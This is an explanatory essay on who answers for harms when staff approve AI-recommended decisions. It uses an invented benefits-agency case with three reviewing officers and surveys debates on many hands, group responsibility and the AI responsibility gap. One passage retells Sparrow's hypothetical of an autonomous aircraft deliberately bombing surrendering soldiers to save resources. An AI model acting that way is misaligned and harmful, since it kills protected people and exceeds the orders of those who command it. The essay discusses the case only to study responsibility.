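# Responsibility for collective harms when humans approve AI-driven decisions

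## What it means to answer for a harm that many people caused

Many institutions now let an AI system recommend decisions about people and ask a staff member to approve each recommendation before it takes effect. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit as common settings. The approver is the person whose sign-off the institution requires or records. Approvers are there to catch mistakes, but they miss some. When they miss the same kind of mistake hundreds of times, with several people signing each file, they can cause great harm even though no one person did anything that looks terrible.

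Long before AI, philosophers and lawyers asked who must answer for harms caused by committees, companies and governments. An AI system also shapes the decision but cannot answer for the harm, so only the people and the institution can. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) exclude AI systems because no legal system treats them as legal persons and they cannot choose not to act as they do.

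### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsibility" covers several different relations between a person and an outcome, and much confusion about approvers comes from mixing them up. Porter and colleagues start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classification. Adding answerability gives five relations.

- A person is *causally responsible* for an outcome if her act was one of its causes. Someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect: she caused it, whatever else is true of her.
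- An outcome is *attributable* to a person if she brought it about by her own choice, knowing roughly what she was doing. A driver who runs a red light to save time is the author of the crash; a driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel is only among its causes.
- A person is *answerable* for an outcome if others may properly demand that she explain and justify her part in it. A professor lets an AI agent manage her mail, the agent turns down a student's requests for supervision for weeks, and she owes the student an explanation.
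- A person is *blameworthy* if she deserves resentment or reproach, which takes fault as well as involvement. The same professor would be blameworthy if she had noticed the refusals and let them continue because students bored her.
- A person or organisation is *legally liable* if a court may impose punishment or compensation. An employer may have to pay for damage that an employee carelessly caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

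The switch example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, and the professor example is adapted from a case in Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

Some of these relations depend on others. On Porter and colleagues' account, a person is the author of an outcome only if she helped to cause it, and she is blameworthy for it only if she is its author and also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. Her act need only have been one of the causes. To decide whether it was, they suggest the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. An approver can therefore admit to being a cause and still keep most of her defence against blame.

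Answerability falls between involvement and blame. According to Baum and colleagues, a person who must answer for a harm has two good replies. She can offer a justification, which denies that she did anything wrong, for example because the student's requests really were less urgent than the rest of the mail. Or she can offer an excuse, which concedes the wrong but denies that she deserves blame for it, perhaps because she could not reasonably have known. She may be blamed only if both fail. Philosophers also use the word in other senses. David Shoemaker, for example, ties answerability to a person's evaluative judgements and distinguishes it from accountability, which concerns her regard for others. For approvers, it is enough to use the word in its plain sense, that others can properly demand their reasons.

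### The control condition and the knowledge condition

Most philosophers accept two conditions on blame. The person must have had enough control over what she did and been aware enough of what she was doing and what it would lead to.

Philosophers have long disputed how much control a person needs to be responsible for an act. A natural view is that she must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this view in 1969 with an invented case. Jones decides to do something and does it for his own reasons, unaware that Black would have made him do it had he wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Many philosophers have concluded that responsibility depends on how the act actually came about, in particular on whether the person was responding to reasons. Critics reply that Black could be certain what Jones would do only if something already determined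 it, in which case the example assumes what it set out to prove. Unlike Jones, an approver could usually have refused, but she may not have been able to change the result by refusing.

The knowledge condition has more parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, which throws Mary to the floor and breaks her arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems he must have been aware of four things: what he was doing (starting a treadmill with someone on it), its moral significance, its likely consequences, and that he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute all four. On consequences, some require that John foresaw an injury of just this kind, and others only that he foresaw that somebody might be hurt. The looser requirement makes it much easier to blame an official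 who knows that a wrong decision hurts people but does not know which family will lose its home.

Another dispute is whether a person can be blamed only if she was consciously thinking of the relevant facts at the time. One camp says yes. The other says that knowledge she could have called up is enough, and points to a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The second view is more convincing when applied to people who approve AI decisions. If only conscious thoughts counted, an official who had learned in training how often the system errs could escape blame by never thinking about it while approving its decisions.

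Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for being ignorant. If John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would still blame him. It is harder to explain why throwing the booklet away was blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John must have known, when he did it, that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something that mattered. If he didn't know that either, he is to blame only if that ignorance resulted from a still earlier act for which he was to blame. Applied strictly, this argument excuses many people whom we would ordinarily blame, and most replies to it hold that people can be blameworthy with less awareness than it requires.

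### Looking back and looking ahead

The discussion so far concerns responsibility for what has already happened, but "responsible" can also refer to duties about the future. A surgeon, for example, is responsible for guarding against harm in the operating theatre before anything has gone wrong. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what a person must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand. An approver's job description therefore matters morally, because it helps determine what others can later ask her to explain.

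It also matters whether the duty was sensible. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the time and support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over a self-driving vehicle instantly.

Forward-looking responsibility also covers repair. A public body may have to pay back money it wrongly withheld and change its procedures whether or not anyone deserves blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, warns against treating these questions as one, because a requirement that AI systems be explainable may give the public better information and still leave nobody culpable for a harm. An inquiry can also find a culprit without leading to any change in the procedure.

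### Collective harm, and the group as against its members

A collective harm is one that the acts of several people produce together, whether or not they coordinated or were at fault. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) describes how the members of an organisation may each act reasonably in the circumstances, or be only slightly at fault, yet jointly produce something very harmful. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. The inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding the responsible individuals in such cases the problem of many hands. A related worry, the responsibility gap, is that with AI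 there may be nobody who meets the conditions for responsibility at all.

One response is to hold the company itself responsible. List defends this for organised groups that can make moral judgements about their choices, have the information to do so, and control what they do. A corporation or a government agency might qualify. A crowd of pedestrians whose movements cause a stampede does not, and List thinks it is a mistake to speak of a responsibility gap there if nobody did anything wrong. He adds that a group isn't responsible just because it would be unfortunate if nobody were. In some cases, there may be nobody who is responsible. Individualists accept this and hold that only human beings can bear responsibility.

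A verdict on a group does not settle the verdict on its members, whichever view of groups is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes collective responsibility, which belongs to the organisation as a single agent, from shared responsibility, which belongs to individuals who contributed to the harm as members. Peter French, who believes that organisations can bear collective responsibility, points out that blaming a group neither blames nor clears any particular person in it. Joel Feinberg held that members should be held liable only if they share in the fault in some way, and that their share depends on factors such as initiative, authority and the importance of the task. So even if an agency is to blame, that may be no defence for the official who signed the decision.

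### Three positions an approver can occupy

Official documents use the terms "human oversight" and "human in the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the positions a person can hold by what would happen if that person did nothing.

A person is a human *in* the loop if the system makes a recommendation and no decision is made until she authorises it. She remains one no matter how routinely she approves its recommendations.

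A person is a switch, or a human *on* the loop, if the decision will go ahead when she does nothing but she has the power to stop or change it. She is a gate if the decision goes ahead only when she approves it. An older scale of automation places these roles one step apart. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object and then acts. Baum and Laux argue that this one step changes the person's causal role altogether.

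The remaining position is that of someone who reviews decisions afterwards, in weekly logs or audits. She can have the system corrected for the future, but the decisions she reviews have already taken effect. (She is not in this position if the institution holds a week's decisions back until she has reviewed them.) *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar three-part scheme, in which a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It notes that case-by-case approval is the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while aggregate review can handle the volume but detects individual harm late.

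A gate carries the most causal responsibility, because nothing happens without her. But Baum and Laux observe that someone who clicks "approve" on every file without judging any provides no real oversight, and that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better. Both a person's causal position and the quality of her attention affect what she has to answer for.

### The three-reviewer case

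In this invented case, a benefits agency uses an AI model to look for payments that should stop. The model recommends stopping one family's payment. Three officers, A, B and C, review the recommendation separately, and the payment stops if at least two approve. All three approve. The recommendation is wrong, and the family goes without money it was entitled to.

Real institutions have reasons to build something like this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU bodies, includes a "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person independently checks decisions with serious effects, such as a withdrawal of funds, and a documented tie-breaker settles disagreements. The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for biometric identification. With some exceptions, *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, bars anyone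 from acting on a high-risk system's identification of a person until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Under the two-of-three rule, the panel as a whole is a gate, since no payment stops without two approvals. An individual officer such as A is not a gate on Baum and Laux's definition, because B and C can stop the payment without her. She is not a switch either, because she cannot block them. Since all three officers approved, no single signature was decisive, though A's and B's each would have been if C had not approved.

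One wrongly stopped payment already fits the definition of a collective harm, because three people contributed to it. If the same thing happens to a thousand families, the files contain three thousand approvals, when two thousand would have been enough. No one can tell from the records which thousand were surplus.

The case leaves open how long each officer had, whether a careful reading of the file would have exposed the error, and what the officers knew about the model's record, because the verdict may depend on these facts. When the families demand an explanation, each officer can say any of the following.

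- "The model chose." She denies that the decision was hers. She added a signature to a conclusion that a machine had already reached, by a route she may have been unable to inspect.
- "The others signed too." This could mean that her share of the blame is small. It could also mean that two colleagues' agreement gave her reason to think the recommendation sound, though that works only if she knew of their approvals before she gave her own.
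- "My refusal would have changed nothing." Strictly this is not an excuse, since it admits no wrong that needs excusing; it denies that her act made a difference. On the facts of the case it is true, and it is equally true of all three officers in all thousand files.
- "I had no time." She appeals to both conditions on blame at once: with a few minutes for each file she could neither find the error nor do the job properly. Whether this clears her may depend on who set the pace, and on whether she could have objected to it before she started signing.

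## The problem of many hands

When a benefits agency wrongly stops a thousand payments, the officers who signed are only some of the people involved. Others bought the model, decided how suspicious a family must look before the model flags it, and set the number of files an officer should clear in a day. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described this problem of many hands in government and argued that the two usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. One response blames whoever is at the top, and the other blames everyone, or only the organisation.

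### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

Under the hierarchical model, the person highest in the chain of authority is responsible. A student summary of the 1980 article, Wikisum's *Thompson*, names Max Weber as an advocate of this model and records two objections: leaders control their subordinates only imperfectly, so they would be blamed for things they could not have stopped, and they seem suspiciously willing to accept the blame. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes "taking responsibility" as a ritual after which the leader usually suffers little and the search for the people who made the mistakes often ends. If the agency's director accepts full responsibility on television and keeps her job, the families still don't know why three officers approved the decision. If she bought the model knowing how often it was wrong, she bears some responsibility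 for that choice, whatever her rank.

The collective model doesn't distinguish between the members of a group. Suppose that in the three-reviewer case C refuses, and the payment stops because A and B approve. If everyone on the panel is equally to blame, C is as guilty as the colleagues she voted against. If only the agency is to blame, A and B escape blame along with her. Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, not to fining or condemning it.

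### Thompson's test and the excuses

Thompson would judge officials individually. An official is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do was a cause of it, and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. This test combines causal responsibility with the knowledge and control conditions, so much depends on which excuses defeat these conditions.

Officials in organisations can often truthfully say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because one official can easily replace another. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuses one official, it excuses the others too, leaving nobody responsible. He therefore loosens the but-for test, under which an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In his version, an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence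 of any other act sufficient to produce it.

Thompson's argument shows the consequences of accepting the excuse, but not that the excuse is false, because it might be true that nobody is responsible. The loosened test also fits the three officers badly. It works when two people each do enough to cause the harm alone, because ignoring one person's act makes the other's necessary. But no single approval stops a payment, and B's and C's approvals are sufficient only as a pair. A's approval becomes necessary if we ignore one of them but stops nothing if we ignore both, and the test doesn't specify which to do. Wikisum similarly objects that Thompson never explains what makes an act a cause and that his account fits voting poorly.

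The excuse is stronger when it comes with a justification. The Nazi officer Kurt Gerstein stayed at his post to keep someone worse from taking it. An approver could say something similar if she refused recommendations that her replacement would have approved, but not if she approved everything.

Another excuse is "It's not my job". Thompson allows it for people who really are remote from the decision, and sometimes for advisers, since somebody else decided. The adviser's excuse doesn't fit an officer who blames the model, because the model's output was the advice and she was one of the people deciding.

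Thompson is strict about when ignorance excuses a manager. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular team would skip a particular procedure is still responsible if he should have known that such mistakes were likely, for instance because the company gave its crews strong reasons to finish fast. The same applies to a manager who allows four minutes for each benefits file. Whether it applies to the officers depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the model's errors.

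Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they didn't choose their options. Thompson compares them with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and we should judge him by the alternatives he had. For A, these might include refusing the file, asking for more time or complaining about the pace.

Thompson also advises describing outcomes narrowly. After an oil spill, it may be easy to identify who skipped the usual precautions at the well, even if it is impossible to say who caused the environmental damage. Similarly, A may have to answer for approving one family's file without opening it, even if A cannot answer for a thousand families' losses. This makes responsible individuals much easier to find, but partly by changing the question, because the family wants someone to answer for the missing money as well as for the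 unopened file.

### Three difficulties under one name

"The problem of many hands" now refers to at least three difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI reduces to many hands and collective agency, but the strength of that argument depends on which difficulty is meant.

Sometimes nobody knows who did what. Investigators can often find out, but they may prefer not to. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson complains that the commission wrote in its report that information "was not shared" without naming who failed to share it, so nobody could tell which jobs needed redesigning. The benefits agency has its officers' signatures,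 but it may have no record of who decided which families the model should flag.

In other cases, the facts are clear and nobody meets the conditions for blame. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem as one where we can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome, but none of the individuals. Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, gives the example of a dozen pilots who destroy a town because a typing error has tripled their bomb load. The officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill, fog hides the damage and the enemy has jammed the radios, so better records would not identify anyone to blame. Philip Pettit calls this a problem of "no hands", although Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral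 Responsibility*, think that philosophers reach this conclusion too quickly.

In other cases, several people are at fault, but their faults seem too small for the harm. Thompson accepts that even if we blamed everyone as much as we fairly could, the damage from a financial crisis would still exceed the sum of what individuals did wrong.

This seems to treat blame as a fixed quantity to be divided up, which is doubtful. Miller imagines ten people who want a man dead and together pull a lever too heavy for fewer than ten. Each is responsible for the murder, not for a tenth of it. Thompson (2004) himself says in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault matching shares of compensation. So adding more people doesn't in itself reduce anyone's blame. The difficulty is real where each person's fault is minor, such as a hurried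 signature or an unspoken doubt. Even then, minor faults can accumulate, as when the same three officers handle all thousand files and each has a thousand hurried signatures to explain.

### Holding the agency itself responsible

If the individuals' faults don't match the harm, perhaps the remaining responsibility belongs to the organisation. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this answer for organisations that are agents in their own right. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them. A thermostat meets this definition, so List also requires a group to have moral judgement, information and control before it can be responsible.

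List draws on the social sciences to argue that groups really are agents. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and some theorists of international relations do the same with states. He reasons that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have good but not conclusive reason to believe it is one. A sceptic could reply that a longer explanation in terms of its members would work just as well.

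He also denies that a group's responsibility must reduce to that of its members. A person acts by means of her muscles and brain, but the action is hers, not theirs. An obvious objection is that employees, unlike muscles, can deliberate. List replies that even if some other agent took over the work of a person's cerebellum, her actions would still be hers. That is a fair defence of group action, but the substitute agent could still be guilty of wrongdoing of its own. If a group votes separately on the questions that lead to a verdict, it can even reach one that none of its members accepts.

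The benefits agency easily qualifies as an agent because it keeps records of who is entitled to what, aims to pay those people, and acts accordingly. It is less clear that it can make moral judgements. Suppose that officers can only approve or refuse, another department hears appeals, and nobody tells the model's managers how those appeals end. The agency then cannot recognise that it is treating families wrongly. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that we can't hold a group morally responsible if its procedures prevent members from presenting moral reasons to it. This implies that a worse-designed agency has a better excuse.

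List suggests closing this loophole in advance. The law could require a powerful organisation to show that its procedures make it fit to bear responsibility before allowing it to operate where the stakes are high. The owner of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* might have failed such a test, in which case it would never have received permission to run ferries. This requirement would protect future claimants, but not families whose payments an unfit agency has already stopped.

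List says that individuals may be responsible for a group's conduct if they knowingly and voluntarily enacted it, authorised it or designed the organisation, and that how much they are responsible for varies from case to case. Officers A, B and C enacted the agency's conduct. Blaming the agency would still affect individuals, because a fine would come out of public money and, as Thompson points out, individual officials would have to carry out any reforms.

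### Which groups can bear responsibility

People who blame "the system" may mean the agency, the officers or everyone who uses the same software. Collins separates three kinds of collective. The members of a diffuse collective neither work together towards a goal nor share a procedure for making decisions. The members of a teleological collective pursue a common goal and respond to one another in doing so, but the group has no decision procedure. An agential collective has a decision procedure, and we can attribute its decisions to the group itself. Collins then asks whether each kind can cause a harm, deserve blame for it or have a duty to do something about it.

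| Collective | Collins's example | Cause | Blame | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Everyone who uses plastic | Yes, if the group as a whole made the difference | No | No |
| Teleological | The fossil fuel lobby | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not | No |
| Agential | BP | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it produced the harm and had a bad enough will | Yes, if it is able to act and something justifies the duty |

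Collins explains the causal column with the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a huge area of floating plastic. If Coca-Cola had made no bottles, a competitor's might have floated there instead. The amount of plastic that users threw away together made the difference. She borrows the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. If it pecks at a crimson target, it does so because the target is red, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. The other two columns depend on whether the group can make its own decisions. Plastic users can't, and a lobby has only its members' matching intentions.

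All the agencies that bought the same model would be a diffuse collective. They may jointly have caused great hardship, but there is no group to blame. Officers in one office who help each other clear a backlog are a teleological collective. The agency itself is an agential collective, although Collins adds the condition that the harm must depend on how the organisation works, and not on one employee exceeding her role. A thousand similar errors that would have occurred whichever officers were on duty meet this condition.

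The panel of three is harder to classify. It has a decision rule, but the rule counts approvals without considering reasons. If the officers can't raise a moral concern with the panel, the panel fails Collins's test for blame, leaving the agency above it and its individual members as the candidates for blame.

Collins's view of causation gives those individuals some defence. She holds that plastic users caused the garbage patch as a group, but that no individual user did. By the same reasoning, the payment stopped because at least two officers approved, and A's signature is too specific to be the cause. Yet Collins still blames the members of harmful groups. Each plastics lobbyist, for example, is to blame for pursuing the lobby's goal, encouraging others to do so and joining a group that does harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz would tend to blame each lobbyist for the entire harm, but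 Collins does not. Her account of blame is difficult to extend to officers whose goal was to pay the right people.

### What members owe

Miller thinks that philosophers turn to group responsibility too soon. A group feels no guilt or pressure of its own, so somebody in it has to feel moved to put things right. But if the group's blame passes down to its members, it reaches people who did nothing wrong. Miller imagines an engineer at a car company who votes against an unsafe ignition switch, pleads with her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a warning. The company demotes her for this. When the switch kills six drivers, it would be unfair to blame her just for working there.

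Miller instead expects more of individuals when they act as part of a group. Groups extend the reach of a decision. A driver who buys one replacement part can ignore a tiny chance that it will fail, but a manufacturer buying a million parts can't. Groups also divide up decisions so that no one sees the whole. Members therefore have to investigate more than they would when acting alone, and to raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

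Members with enough knowledge and authority to change the rules have a further duty, which Miller calls caretaker responsibility. Like a child, a group can't be relied on to take moral care by itself, so those in charge must design its procedures to take account of moral concerns. In the ignition case, Miller blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering when his colleagues had doubts, and the other engineers for not pressing their doubts outside the official channels. Miller also blames whoever created an approval process with only three reviewers, a majority vote, a single report that left out dissents, and no appeal.

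The benefits agency's process looks much the same. On this view, the families should ask who adopted the two-of-three rule, who set the pace and who could have sent the results of appeals back to the people running the model. Responsibility also depends on when the errors were discovered. Miller would excuse an airline for a crash from a wholly unexpected combination of causes, but probably not for a second crash of the same kind, even if the first happened to another airline. The agency's managers likewise have less excuse each time an appeal overturns a decision.

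Assigning caretaker responsibility can raise the problem of many hands again. Thompson observes that many people shape an organisation over many years, that some have left, and that the people who knew of a defect were often not the ones with the power to fix it. His remedy is to appoint named overseers beforehand to watch for such defects and make or recommend structural changes. At the agency, one official might track how often appeals overturn approvals and have the power to suspend the model. Thompson admits that overseers' need for independence conflicts with their need for inside knowledge, which they tend to get from friends in the organisation.

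On Miller's account, ordinary officers bear less responsibility, but they still bear some. Miller excuses members who knew nothing of the decision and how the group made it, or who were in no position to influence either. Officer A had the file in front of her, so she can't claim that she knew nothing. If she had doubts about the model, she should have reported them. It is less clear whether she could have influenced the decision. Her refusal alone would not have saved the payment, though she might have persuaded B or C to refuse as well. Miller thinks people can have a duty to try to organise others, as when sunbathers could save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. But the agency has its officers review files separately, and if it also forbids them to confer, A could not have tried without breaking its rules.

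## The responsibility gap attributed to AI

Unlike most of the excuses discussed so far, "the model chose" is available only when a computer is involved. An officer who uses it can borrow an argument from Andreas Matthias, who held in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine that learns can cause harm for which no human being is responsible.

### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps.

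1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has this control as long as the machine works as specified. If it doesn't, the responsibility falls on the manufacturer.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its operator nor its manufacturer can fully predict or control what it does.
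4. Nobody else has enough control either, so nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. The manual for a more complicated machine likewise describes what the operator should expect, and so passes control to her.

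For the third step, he imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, even if its designers can prove that it will eventually do its job as well as possible.

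The third step is weaker for the benefits agency than for the lift, because an agency can train a model once, stop it from learning further, and test it on old files with known answers. Matthias would reply that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, and that test results are only statistics, so knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will.

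That is true, but people are often responsible for harms without any guarantee about them. Suppose the agency's tests show that three in a hundred recommendations are wrong. Its managers can't say which families will lose money, but they know that a thousand recommendations will include about thirty mistakes. If the knowledge condition requires only foreseeing that *somebody* will be hurt, the managers meet it.

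The fourth step raises the separate question of why we shouldn't simply call these harms accidents. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute delay on every signal. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, society bears the cost, and Matthias sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks learning machines are different because we will use them more and more, and for tasks we can't do without, so cases with nobody to hold responsible will become common.

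### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about weapons. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would require too many resources. If a human pilot did this, we would charge him with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge here.

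The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A truly autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because she accepted a risk when she sent the weapon out. We similarly hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what they do.

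The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering we would take seriously. The machine would have to suffer in a way that made us feel we owed it something if we found we had punished it by mistake. He doubts that any machine ever will.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear full responsibility. Because he also believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

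Sparrow's argument gives the benefits agency a weaker defence than it might seem to. The aircraft in his example understands the situation and acts for its own reasons. A model that scores files for signs of overpayment does neither, and is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict its mistakes. By Sparrow's reasoning, the official who deploys the model resembles the officer who fires the artillery.

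### Four gaps at the benefits agency

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps and argues that systems that don't learn can also cause them. Each gap could occur at the agency.

- A *culpability gap* occurs when people act wrongly but all have a legitimate excuse. The model passed its tests, another department supplied an out-of-date income record, and officer A had no way of knowing that it was out of date. The family loses its payment and nobody is to blame.
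- A *moral accountability gap* occurs when people can't make sense of their own conduct or explain it to one another. The mother asks A why she agreed to stop the payment, and A can only answer that the score was high.
- A *public accountability gap* occurs when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. A member of parliament asks how the model selects families, and the agency replies that the contractor won't disclose it.
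- An *active responsibility gap* occurs when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The agency's data analyst believes that her job is to improve the model's accuracy and that hardship is a matter for the officers. The officers know that they should check the files, but have never learned to resist the pressure to clear the queue.

The third example is close to real events. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare. They add that case officers in public agencies used to meet claimants and had considerable freedom to decide. With digital systems, much of that freedom has passed to the people who translate legislation into software and prepare the data, whose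 work the public seldom sees. A's name may therefore be on a decision largely shaped by people she has never met.

Da Silva would use the term "responsibility gap" only for a mismatch between how much responsibility we strongly feel somebody should bear and how much our best theories allow us to assign, so he would not apply it to all of these. On his definition, a gap can exist even if some people are partly responsible. This fits the agency better than a definition that requires nobody to be responsible, since a few officers might deserve mild blame for a very large harm.

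### Whether there is a gap, and whether it would matter

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to Da Silva, Tigard argues that people see gaps because they look only for someone to blame, although responsibility also includes other practices, such as demanding reasons. Even if A isn't to blame, the family can ask her to justify what she did. This usefully corrects Matthias, whose conclusion covers all responsibility although his argument mostly concerns blame. But Da Silva points out that if there are several kinds of responsibility, each may have its own gap, and closing one may not close another. If an officer can say only that the score was high, the family has no one to blame and hasn't been given a reason either.

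In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when gaps arise, without denying that they are possible. On his definition, there is a gap only if a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle by herself and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. It injures some bystanders. She could not control the vehicle or predict what it would do, but she is obviously to blame. Autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness, let alone malice, so a gap can arise only if everyone took proper care. Königs says nobody has described conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause damage, but is blameless because the machine is autonomous.

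Königs then argues that any remaining gaps would do little harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can legitimately avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless people can't legitimately avoid it, so they have as much reason to be careful as before. Sparrow argued that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. Königs answers that an army could show respect in other ways, such as by building monuments to the dead, and that saving even one life matters more than sending the right message.

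Königs's reply about incentives depends on knowing what proper care is. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had compared AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci respond that we know what reasonable precautions are for bridges, but that this is disputed for AI. For example, nobody has settled how long an officer should spend on a file that a model has already assessed. Königs also sets aside the problem of many hands, so the engineer in his example works alone, whereas at the agency a dozen people may each have been slightly careless.

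In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Marc Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that needn't trouble anyone makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This part of the dispute is largely verbal, because Königs had already said that if "gap" means a *problematic* absence of responsibility, he would say there are no gaps.

Demirtas (2023) takes a more radical view in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepting Matthias's conclusion but denying that it matters. Demirtas argues that how much blame people deserve depends only on things internal to them, such as what they were aware of and the control they exercised over their own choices, and not on the consequences. What an AI system does is at most a consequence of what people did, so no one is responsible for it. But Demirtas thinks the same is true of older technologies, and that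 this doesn't rule out just punishment or a duty to make reparation to the victims. Demirtas therefore concludes that the gap is no objection to using AI.

Suppose that A, one of the three officers, approves two recommendations without opening either file, and that one is right and the other wrong. Internalism implies that she is equally blameworthy for both approvals. She cannot excuse herself by saying that her refusal would have changed nothing, because her blame does not depend on what her signature changed. This is partly right, since careless approvers are often just lucky when no harm results. But internalism also implies that nobody deserves blame for the family's loss itself, which is harder to accept. An internalist would have to say the same if three officers with no computer had stopped the payment out of spite.

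Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, also accepts that there are gaps, but argues that our practices of praise and blame are so flawed that we shouldn't try to rescue them. On this view, we should aim to reduce harm and encourage people to behave responsibly, and AI doesn't prevent us from doing either. Families who want their money back might agree, but probably not those who want somebody to admit having wronged them.

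### Many hands again

If autonomy excuses so little, AI may not have created a new problem. Joan Llorca Albareda argues for this in *Uncovering the gap* with a dilemma. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, the gap is the problem of many hands, and if we stop, we have to accept that collective agents can be responsible.

Which of these applies depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. *Uncovering the gap* considers three possibilities. The system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, in which case Llorca Albareda thinks we should understand it as we would a responsible collective. It might be a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, or it might not be a moral agent at all. In the last two cases, we can hold only humans responsible, and there are usually many of them. The benefits model clearly falls under one of these two cases, so the agency faces the first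 half of the dilemma.

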